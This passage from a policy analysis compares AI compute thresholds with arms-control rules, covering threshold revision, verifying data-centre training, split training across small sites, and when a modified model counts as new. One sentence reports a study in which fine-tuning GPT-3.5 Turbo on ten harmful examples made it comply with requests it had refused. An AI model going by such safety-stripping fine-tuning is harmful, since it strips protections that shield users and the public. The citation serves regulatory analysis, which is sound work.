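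A company with a billion users may do better with the larger training run, but someone who wants 10,000 answers about how to build one weapon would need only 2 × 10^20 operations. The trade therefore takes the least computation for the uses that matter most for a safety threshold, where a few good answers are enough.

The missile regime could handle the trade-off between payload and range because the rocket equation shows how much range a missile gains when its payload is reduced. AI has no such equation for trading training compute against compute spent during use, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that the equivalence between them could change from one task to another. Some tasks may gain a great deal from longer reasoning and others almost nothing, so adding the two kinds of compute doesn't give a reliable total.

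Every threshold regime that *Beyond Training* (2026) examines attaches its duties to training compute, not to compute spent in use. Drafters can still borrow the idea of inherent capability from the missile rules, which assume a full tank and the best trajectory. They could require testers to give a model as much computation per answer as a determined user could afford.

### Why drafters still use compute

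A government can act on a compute threshold before a model exists, which no capability test allows. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. A test on the finished model comes too late if the aim is to prevent a dangerous model rather than manage one.

Large training runs are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to locate. For a 90-day run at 40 percent of peak speed, the thresholds correspond to these numbers of chips:

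| Training run | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | about 32,500 |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 3,250 |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 325 |

The case for defining controlled AI models by training compute is therefore strongest at a threshold of 10^26 operations, where the hardware required is easy to notice. The case weakens as the threshold falls, and a rule meant to guard against a fixed level of danger has to keep lowering the threshold. Newer chips make the problem worse because each one does more computation, so fewer are needed to reach a given threshold.

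Detecting a data centre also does not show how its owner used it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU and the United States relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them. With missile tests, each side could at least take its own measurements of the other's tests by radar.

Compute alone is a poor measure of danger, as critics argue and many defenders of compute thresholds accept. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* describes compute as an imperfect but easy way to pick out models for closer attention. On that view, the threshold only has to catch most of the dangerous models, and a second test can exempt the harmless ones. A treaty that bans training above a threshold needs a much more accurate one, because models above it would never be trained and so could not be tested.

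### Capability tests as thresholds

Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, write and update a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks. The definition would treat a distilled model and its parent alike if they could do the same things. It would also exempt large models that pose no unusual danger.

The result of a capability test, like a missile's demonstrated range, shows only the minimum a system can do. A low score is weaker evidence of what a model can't do than a high score is of what it can, because testers may have prompted the model poorly or allowed too little computation, or the developer may have trained it to do worse on the test.

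Testing also takes skilled people. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If 30 developers contested their classification in one year, the unit would have about one person per case, even if it did no other work. According to the Commission's guidelines, outside evaluators may also use inconsistent methods at first.

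For now, capability tests work better as a second stage after a compute threshold than as a replacement for it. LawAI, a legal research group, recommends that California use compute as the initial filter and capability evaluations as a complement. The AI Act takes a similar approach, because its compute threshold creates a presumption that evidence about capabilities can overturn in either direction.

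### Adding a second condition

Lawmakers have also combined compute and cost thresholds. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A model had to meet both conditions, just as a missile must meet both a range and a payload threshold to fall in Category I.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection that the cost of 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. At the later price, $100 million buys about 3.2 × 10^26 operations. The cost condition would therefore have more than tripled the effective threshold without any vote to change it, while better methods were making each operation more useful.

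California's current revenue test avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on the price of chips. It spares small companies the heaviest duties, but revenue is a weak proxy for danger. A new company could raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it had $500 million in sales.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes going further by regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, instead of defining the models. A regulator could then follow a company's work as its methods changed, without having to decide whether each new model crossed a threshold. The approach suits domestic law better than a treaty, because a government can build a powerful model through a small laboratory or its own army.

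A rule can also rely on judgment, as the missile regime's intent rule has since 1993. The EU can similarly designate smaller models, though it judges their capability and impact rather than their purpose. The draft treaty instead presumes intent, treating any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser has to prove only the breach. This makes enforcement easier, but the presumption does not apply to a dangerous model trained below the limits.

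### Who changes the number, and when

Every compute threshold needs revision, so the procedure for revising it matters nearly as much as the first figure. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but sets no date. The Commission planned to brief governments on an update in September 2025 and listed a review among its priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one. *Beyond Training*, published in September, still gives the threshold as 10^25.

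California requires an annual review of its definitions. But lawmakers removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust them by regulation, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Reviewers can recommend a new number, but only the legislature can change it.

The draft treaty allows faster changes, since the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree. The missile regime's consensus rule did limited harm to its threshold because the physics of missiles stayed the same. With AI, a deadlock would weaken the treaty every year and benefit whichever government wanted looser limits.

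Negotiators could reverse that incentive by writing the reductions into the text, for example by having the limits fall threefold each year unless both governments agreed to hold them. A government that wanted looser limits would then have to persuade the other. But this schedule could not run for long. If the cluster limit fell at the same rate, it would drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three, and inspectors would have to look for single chips.

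## Counting computing work that inspectors cannot observe

A limit on training compute is hard to check from outside, because a data centre that trains models looks the same from space as one that answers users' questions. Drafters could attribute a set amount of training compute to each data centre, much as START I attributed a set number of warheads to each type of missile.

### A draft attribution rule

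Such a rule might have four parts.

1. The owner declares every site with at least 10 MW of IT power, which is the power available to the computers themselves, without cooling.
2. The parties credit each site with the most training its power could support in a year, assuming the most efficient AI chips on the market.
3. The owner can reduce the credit by showing, with agreed evidence, that the site spent part of the year on other work.
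4. If the parties find an undeclared site, they credit it in full and treat the failure to declare it as a breach.

*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellite detection becomes unreliable below roughly the 10 MW level. The third part puts the burden of proof on the owner, as SALT II did when it counted every bomber of a type except those that looked different.

### The rule applied to Colossus 2

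Colossus 2 is SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The research group Epoch AI estimated its IT power at 946 MW in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A rough first calculation can assume that each chip uses 1.4 kW, has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and reaches 40 percent of that speed in practice.

1. Dividing 946 MW by 1.4 kW gives about 676,000 chips.
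2. At 40 percent of peak, they perform 2.7 × 10^20 operations per second.
3. They reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, in about 370,000 seconds, or 4.3 days.

The real chips are fewer and faster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the total at 110,000 Nvidia GB200s and about 330,000 GB300s, based on the company's securities filing. Each chip draws about 2.15 kW, including its share of the other computing equipment, and can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which developers can also use for training.

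| Basis of the estimate | Chips | Peak operations per second, per chip | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round assumptions | 676,000 | 1 × 10^15 | 4.3 |
| Installed chips, 16-bit | 440,000 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 2.6 |
| Installed chips, 8-bit | 440,000 | 5 × 10^15 | 1.3 |

The longest estimate is more than three times the shortest, but all of them are under a week. According to Epoch AI, the site has since grown to 1,246 MW and the computing power of 1,475,000 H100s, which cuts the 16-bit estimate to about two days.

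Power is a worse guide to computing speed at sites whose owners disclose less. Epoch AI often infers a site's power from its cooling equipment. In September 2025, images of Colossus 2 showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW. Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. How much computing speed that power supports depends on the chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the estimate for a Huawei site at Wuhu from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 after revising the mix of chips inside, while the power estimate changed only from 199 to 197 MW. Lake Mariner, a site used by Anthropic, has 293,000 H100-equivalents on 210 MW, about five times as much computing per megawatt as Wuhu.

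A worst-case rule would have to use the Lake Mariner rate for both, because Huawei could install better chips without changing the outside of the building. Wuhu would then count as about 275,000 H100-equivalents. The rate would also need regular revision. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate that chips' performance per watt rises by a factor of 1.6 each year, so in three years the same power could support about four times as much training.

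### Why the rule needs a discount or proof of use

Colossus 2 could do a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2.6 days, or 139 such runs in a year. A 10 MW site with equally efficient chips would need about eight months to do one. Every site covered by the draft rule would therefore exceed the limit by default, even if it had never trained a model.

Worst-case attribution is workable for missiles because the attributed warheads count toward a total, which negotiators can set high enough to allow for full loads. A limit on the size of a single training run involves no such total, and crediting a site with all the work it could do in a year doesn't distinguish one large forbidden run from a thousand small permitted runs that together use the same compute. Attribution would suit a treaty that capped each country's total AI computing capacity much better, though compliance with such a cap would reveal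 little about the models anyone trained.

Drafters could instead discount the credit, as START I did for bombers. Sites that mainly serve users might count at a tenth of their capacity. At that rate, Colossus 2 would still be credited with almost 14 runs of 10^26 FLOP a year. Only a discount of more than 99 percent would bring its credit below one run, and its owner could then train a forbidden model there in three days, although the site would be counted as unable to complete one in a year.

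The remaining option, proof of use, is demanding. The owner of Colossus 2 would have to account for all but about 2.6 days' worth of the site's work in a year. It would also need evidence from its customers, since Anthropic and the software company Cursor use the site alongside SpaceXAI.

### Ways to prove how a site used its chips

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit made an early proposal of this kind, which was to track chips from the factory and re-run parts of the training that developers declared. Later researchers have kept both ideas and added others.

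*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that declared sites did no other large-scale work, and that there were no undeclared sites. A violator will evade whichever check is weakest, so a strong method for one does not make up for a weak method for another.

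| Evidence | What it can show | Maturity | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who holds each chip, and where | Simple in principle, but chips already sold are hard to trace | Size and location of sites |
| Workload records signed by the chips | Which code and data produced a model | Pilots exist, but a capable state could probably break the security | Models, code and data, if the security fails |
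| Re-running samples of declared work | That the declared work took place | Methods exist, but owners may be able to fake results | Models and data, inside a jointly guarded facility |
| Power meters | Roughly how much work took place | Early experiments | Little beyond the timing of the work |
| Network taps | What data the chips exchanged | Mostly designs | Traffic between chips |
| Network limits | That groups of chips would struggle to train together | Doubtful against low-bandwidth training | Little |
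| Inspections and interviews | Whether equipment and staff accounts match the declaration | Long used in arms control | Whatever inspectors see or staff reveal |

**Chip registries.** A registry records who owns each chip from manufacture to destruction, and inspectors check a random sample. It doesn't record what the chips did, but it would let inspectors base their count on the real chips instead of the worst-case chip that the draft rule assumes. This would cut Wuhu's credit by about four-fifths, so some owners would have a reason to cooperate. Owners would also reveal only modest secrets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

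**Workload records.** A chip can sign a record of the code and data it used. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a related technique, in which agreed code runs on private data and reveals only the result. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that this is good enough to start with for commercial models, but warns against relying on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. That warning seems justified, since Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these security features. A flaw in the hardware may be impossible to repair, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

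For more sensitive work, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a neutral data centre that both sides guard. During training, the owner's hardware would produce cryptographic commitments, which identify data without revealing it. The owner would later bring the data to the neutral site, where computers would confirm that it matched the commitments, run the agreed tests and release only the results. The tests could stay secret too, since an owner who knew them could train a model to pass.

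Inspectors can pick random segments of a declared training run, repeat them and compare the results. This confirms that the declared work happened but doesn't rule out undeclared work alongside it. Inspectors might detect that work with power meters, because every calculation uses energy. But the energy per calculation varies with the numbers, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls.

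*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much work an owner could hide from a power meter on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, inspectors with only a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work in 8-bit numbers runs twice as fast as declared work in 16-bit numbers. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work, and the owner was under the tightest restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9 percent.

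That is a large improvement, but if the same 5.9 percent margin applied to Colossus 2, the hidden work could still reach 10^26 FLOP in about 18 days. Meters are therefore more useful at small sites than at the very large ones that worry governments most.

Other researchers try to detect training from the pattern of power use rather than the total. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models training as producing a regular pulse, because the chips repeat the same cycle of steps, and answering users as producing none. But equipment can remove the pulse by filtering out a narrow band of frequencies around it. Software that classifies workloads faces a similar problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports 95 percent accuracy at identifying training when owners cooperate, but no systematic tests against owners who disguise their training.

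A tap on the connections between chips could show whether the traffic fits the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway device that would record the traffic, but the device is still a schematic design. Tapping every connection would require manufacturers to redesign hardware that sits next to the chip or in the same package.

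A cheaper option is to limit the connections between small groups of chips, so that each group can serve users but the groups can't easily train one large model together. The limit would have to be very tight. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates training across groups that are each no more powerful than 16 H100s. With 100 megabits per second for each group, less than an average American home's download speed, the hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $31 million. At 10 megabits per second, it would cost $2.8 billion. Inspectors could enforce the 10-megabit limit at a declared site, where they can check the cables, but it might interfere with permitted work that moves large files, such as making video.

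**Inspections and staff.** Inspectors can count chips, check seals and cameras, and examine a building during construction for hidden rooms. Staff might also report violations, and large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Projects may need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

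A registry and inspections are the most practical place to start. The main test of declared work would be to re-run it. Inspectors could require the owner to switch off any chips whose work it could not prove, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides. Power meters would probably be much better at confirming that a chip is off than at showing what a running chip is calculating.

### Hidden sites

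Most of these methods work only at sites their owners have declared. A chip registry, a report from staff or intelligence work could expose an undeclared site, but *How to Catch a GPU* explains that smaller sites are harder to spot from their buildings or power use. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

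Those results assume that the owner isn't trying to hide. The study could not rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though it describes the upper end as difficult. At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

Sales records provide a second check that doesn't depend on finding the building. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That roughly limits the size of any hidden site, but the limit is high, at about the size of Colossus 2. A registry of every new chip would stop the number of unaccounted-for chips from growing. Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips rather than data centres for this reason, and because about 500 existing data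 centres have more than 10 MW and could house AI chips without new construction.

### Training split among small sites

An owner could also split a training run across many sites, each below the declaration level. Ordinary training needs very fast links between chips, but newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and then send only compressed changes to the others.

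Rahman estimated the cheapest hardware needed to exceed three thresholds this way within about two years, while keeping each group of chips within the 16-H100 limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

| Threshold | Groups of chips | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The first two rows are a serious problem for a treaty with low limits. The third is less alarming than it looks because splitting the work makes training less efficient. Rahman calculates that the 10^26 FLOP run would produce a model only as good as one from an efficient ordinary run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimates also go well beyond experience, since the largest published run using these methods used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

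Drafting the rule to credit owners instead of sites would solve part of the problem, because an owner with 34 small groups of chips would receive one combined credit. The American chip rule of November 2026 already adds networked data centres together. Combined credit works only for chips the parties know about, so it depends on the registry. Split training needs more chips for the same result, which makes a registry more effective.

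Rahman also recommends limiting the memory of unregistered groups of chips. Each group has to hold its copy of the model, or a large part of it, so less memory means a smaller model and more wasted training. Monitoring internet traffic would be less effective, because the sites could disguise their exchanges as ordinary use. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests lowering the permitted size of unmonitored groups if a memory limit is not enough, but acknowledges that this would make tracking more intrusive.

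### Whether computing is too widespread to count

Critics can object that missiles are a poor model because only governments own them and they have one purpose. Companies all over the world use data centres for banking, weather forecasts and films as well as AI. An estimate from 2023 put the number of data centres above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses use that much electricity. A rule covering all of them would be impossible to enforce and would expose much private activity.

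The reply is that a treaty needs to reach only the largest sites and the most advanced chips. The same 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325. That number is manageable, since the United States alone declared 1,225 deployed missiles and bombers under START I in 2005. The chips come from very few suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors could count chips leaving these factories, as American monitors counted missiles leaving the plant at Votkinsk.

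This answers the objection about numbers better than the one about commercial use. A missile in its silo does the same job for years, but a data centre may change its work every hour, for customers who expect privacy. *How to Catch a GPU* assessed only whether enforcement was technically possible. It did not assess legal and commercial resistance, which could stop a treaty sooner than any technical problem.

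The reply also weakens as better chips and training methods make small sites more capable. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against their capabilities, before smaller developers catch up.

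## Deciding when a modified AI model is a new model

Developers keep changing AI models after the first training run, so a rule that covers a model has to specify how much change makes it a new one. Under the European Commission's main test, a company becomes responsible for a model it has modified if the changes take more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The test needs only two figures, but some of the changes that add most to a model's abilities take hardly any training.

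### How a model changes after training

Some later changes alter a model's weights, its trained parameters, and others leave them alone.

| Change | What the developer does | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Continues training on a large amount of new data | Alters them |
| Fine-tuning | Trains on selected material, such as worked solutions or examples of refusals | Alters them, or adds a small extra set |
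| Distillation | Trains a smaller model on the larger one's outputs | Creates a new set and leaves the larger model unchanged |
| Quantisation | Rounds the weights so that the model runs more cheaply | Alters nearly all of them |
| Merging | Combines the weights of several models | Creates a new set |
| Added tools | Lets the model search the web or run code | None |
| More computation per answer | Lets the model reason for longer or try several times | None |

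A change in the weights is a poor guide to whether a model can do something new. Quantisation alters nearly every weight but usually has little effect on the model's abilities. A model given a search tool can find information that the developer left out of its training data, even though its weights stay the same.

### The one-third rule

Under the AI Act, a model's "provider", normally the company that developed it, has to document the model and, if it is powerful enough, manage its risks. The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on these duties. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' one numerical indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

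Take a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 12.5 trillion training tokens.

1. Its training used 6 × 400 billion × 12.5 trillion, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP.
2. A third of that is 10^25, so a company that uses more than 10^25 FLOP to modify the model becomes a provider.
3. The number of parameters stays the same, so the company reaches the line after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens, a third of the original number.

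For a dense model, the rule effectively measures how much data the modifier uses. The Commission chose a relative figure to treat large and small models equally, since training on the same data takes more operations on a larger model. Its April 2025 draft had used a fixed figure of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. A company modifying the example model would have reached that figure after training on only 1.25 billion tokens.

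If a modifier does not know how much compute the original developer used and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the line at a third of a fixed threshold instead. The line is then about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. For the example model, this fallback is a third of the true line, so a company making a modification of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would become a provider if it lacked the original figure, but not if it had it. Modifiers therefore have a reason to find out the real figure, and a developer can make its model riskier for others to modify by keeping that figure secret.

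A new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider takes on the heavier duties for such models.

The rule appears to be unchanged since 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July survey of recent changes, mentions no revision. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. But its AI Office has begun to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

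### Changes that add up

Suppose the example model goes through five successive changes, each using 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Each change uses half the permitted amount, but together they use 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 83 percent of the original training compute.

| Change | Total added since the original | Share of the original | Line if each modifier starts from the latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 × 10^25 | 17% | 1.00 × 10^25 |
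| Second | 1.0 × 10^25 | 33% | 1.17 × 10^25 |
| Third | 1.5 × 10^25 | 50% | 1.33 × 10^25 |
| Fourth | 2.0 × 10^25 | 67% | 1.50 × 10^25 |
| Fifth | 2.5 × 10^25 | 83% | 1.67 × 10^25 |

The third change crosses the 10^25 threshold if the changes are counted cumulatively, but none crosses it if each is counted separately. The threshold even rises if each modifier treats the version it received as the original.

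Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not settle which reading applies. It advises companies to keep a running total, because both the Act and the guidelines refer elsewhere to cumulative compute and a model's whole life cycle. This is sensible, but it works only if one company makes all the changes. If five companies make one change each, no company's total exceeds 5 × 10^24.

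Responsibility for modifications below the threshold is also unclear. Orrick infers that it stays with the original provider, unless the modifier releases the model under its own name. But the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed, and a provider that publishes a model's weights may never learn who modified them.

The Commission applies a different rule to the original developer. Whatever the developer does to a model after the main training run counts as part of that model, so its own fine-tuning never creates a new one. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the final guidelines made this explicit. The developer must also add the compute it uses for later changes to the model's total. A model that starts at 8 × 10^24 FLOP crosses the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk if the developer later adds 3 ×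 10^24.

This prevents a developer from escaping its duties by calling an updated model new, but it gives developers an incentive to present new models as updates of old ones. Models released in the EU before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission applies the later date to a model's whole life cycle. A developer could heavily retrain an old model in 2026 and still claim the extra time, much as the Soviet Union presented the SS-25 as a modernised SS-13. The EU's 2026 amendments create a similar incentive for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. According to Mayer Brown, systems in service before the new deadlines come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

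California's SB 53 includes later fine-tuning in a model's compute total. A developer that trained a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then made changes of 5 × 10^24 FLOP each would cross the 10^26 threshold with the fifth change. The example model would reach 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the law would not cover it.

California relies on judgment instead of a percentage for models already above the threshold. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Because the law does not define "substantially modified", it can cover a small but dangerous change, but developers have to decide for themselves whether a change qualifies.

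### Whether compute measures the right change

Most of the evidence suggests that a small amount of training can change a model a lot, so a percentage of training compute is probably a poor test of whether a modified model is new.

In 2025 DeepSeek turned its V3 base model into a reasoning model, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct answers to problems. It reported using about 101,000 chip-hours, or 3.6 percent of the 2.8 million used for V3, which is well below the one-third threshold. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. Mathematics suits this method unusually well because a computer can check the answers, so the gain in other subjects may be smaller.

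*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed other cheap improvements, including tools, better prompts and choosing the best of several answers. Most raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Any fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The survey compared published results without running new experiments, but the gap between 1 percent and a fivefold increase is too large for measurement error to explain.

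Small changes can also make a model more dangerous without adding to its abilities. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then complied with many harmful requests it had been trained to refuse.

The rule would also count the example model as new if a company trained it on five trillion tokens in languages it handles badly, even if that didn't make it noticeably more dangerous. START I's 21 percent test measured throw-weight, which limits what a missile can carry, but the compute used in a modification sets no such limit on what the modified model can do.

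Even if the percentage were lowered to 1 percent, most fine-tuning would fall far below the threshold, which for the example model would be 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 125 billion tokens. That threshold might also miss a change like DeepSeek's. Much of the chip time in such training goes into generating answers, when chips perform fewer operations per hour than in ordinary training, so DeepSeek's share of operations was probably well below 3.6 percent.

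Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose comparing the behaviour of the original and modified models. Testers could compare their abilities across many tasks, or their answers to the same questions. This approach is much closer to the Commission's underlying test of a significant change. But a new dangerous skill may affect only a few answers, so testers could miss it if they don't ask the right questions.

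### A fixed baseline with several triggers

Drafters could borrow SALT II's fixed baseline and add triggers for changes that need little training. The baseline would be the last version that went through a full safety assessment, whoever made the later changes. Any of the following would require a new assessment:

1. All later training adds up to more than 1 percent of the baseline's compute.
2. The model beats the baseline by an agreed margin on tests of dangerous abilities.
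3. The model gains a listed kind of tool, such as control of laboratory equipment.
4. Users can spend over ten times as much computation per answer as the assessors did.
5. The owner weakens the safeguards or publishes the weights.
6. Six months pass.

The numbers are illustrative, but several of the triggers have precedents in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI. Developers who sign it agree to reassess their most powerful models when the models' capabilities change materially. The code lists further training, new tools and more computation per answer as possible causes. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the reassessment before releasing the new version. Signatories must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

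A change of use could be another trigger, even if the weights stay the same. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that an AI system can move into a higher legal risk category when someone repurposes it for a high-risk area.

The code also has something close to a fixed baseline. A developer can skip some checks if its model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant benchmarks and has no other difference likely to raise the risk. The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, which makes it hard to move the baseline through a chain of exempted models, each slightly stronger than the last. But the code also accepts models released before its publication as reference models, unless there is reason to think their risks are unacceptable, and some of those may never have had a comparable assessment.

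A longer list of triggers means more assessments. Under the code, at least 20 working days is an appropriate time for most evaluations, so a developer that updated its model every month would be testing almost constantly. The developer could instead run a short automated test first and do a full assessment only if the result differed from the baseline.

The running total in the first trigger would require each company to pass on a record of the training done since the baseline. Someone who modifies downloaded weights in private is unlikely to report it. The company whose small change pushed the total over the threshold would also have to pay for an assessment that earlier modifiers had made necessary.

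### Counting versions together or apart

Developers often have several versions of a model in use at once. They might give vetted researchers a version without the public version's filters, or supply one version to an army and another to businesses. These versions may have identical weights and differ only in their tools, their standing instructions or a separate program that screens requests. A developer can change any of these three things within minutes, far faster than the US Air Force could restore a converted bomber.

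The differences between versions do poorly on the three questions for judging visible differences in aircraft.

| Difference | Tied to the dangerous ability? | Costly to reverse? | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on requests and answers | Yes | No | No |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Yes | No | Only by testing the model |
| Dangerous material left out of training | Yes | Somewhat | Only by testing the model |
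| Tools withheld | Partly | No | No |

Under the European code, developers generally assess the risks of a model's versions together. They have to consider the most advanced versions, the corresponding versions with few or no safeguards, and the versions in wide use. SALT II used a similar default for bombers. Counting versions together is the safer choice for AI models because it does not require anyone to verify differences they cannot see.

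A developer may see little reason to build a safer version if it counts the same as an unsafe one. The EU reduces this problem by letting safeguards help meet the developer's duty to reduce risk, but not qualify the model for an exemption. A treaty could likewise count every version as controlled but allow wider use of those with good safeguards.

Exempting a version on proof that it differs makes sense only if the difference is hard to reverse. The best candidate is a model whose developer left dangerous material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens meant to teach them the missing knowledge.

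That much training takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations by the standard formula, or nine hours on one H100 at 40 percent of its peak speed. This would deter a casual user but not a government. The filtered models could also use dangerous information included with a question, so a search tool might undo much of the benefit of filtering without any training.

Military versions are the hardest to exempt. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the same weights can be part of both a regulated product and an exempt military system. The EU can accept this because it does not try to limit its members' military AI. In a treaty between rivals, exempting civilian versions would be as risky as exempting military ones, because an army could start using a civilian model by copying a file.

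### Fingerprints and controlled hosting

Since versions of a model have no visible differences, drafters need other evidence to tell them apart. One possibility is a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different hash. Inspectors who recorded the hash of the weights they tested could later check that a data centre was running the same weights, without seeing the weights themselves.

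A hash shows whether two files are identical, not how similar they are. Rounding the weights of a banned model would change its hash but leave its abilities almost intact, so a list of banned hashes would be easy to evade. A list of approved hashes would work better if any model not on the list counted as the most dangerous version. The hash would also have to cover the model's filters, instructions and tools. Inspectors would need trustworthy hardware to calculate the hash, and a capable state could probably tamper with that hardware.

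With controlled hosting, the weights stay at a declared site and people use the model over a network. This keeps ordinary users from removing the filters or fine-tuning the model without the owner's knowledge. The European Commission's code already asks developers to keep a registry of every device that stores unreleased weights. Inspectors could check such a registry, but it is meant to stop thieves and dishonest employees, not a dishonest owner.

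Copies are also easy to move. At one byte per weight, the example model takes up 400 gigabytes. Sending a copy out of the site would take just over five minutes at 10 gigabits per second, and less than four days at 10 megabits per second. Controlled hosting can therefore show that a version is at a site, but it can't rule out other copies.

Hashes and hosting are good enough when a commercial developer wants lighter duties for a restricted version and has little reason to cheat. They are too weak to justify exempting a version from a treaty's limits if a government could gain a military advantage from a hidden copy.

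### Attributing one version's abilities to the others

A rule modelled on START I's warhead count for new missile types would treat every version of a model as having a dangerous ability found in any one of them. This is clearly right for versions with identical weights, because anyone who obtains the weights can remove any filters and add any missing tools.

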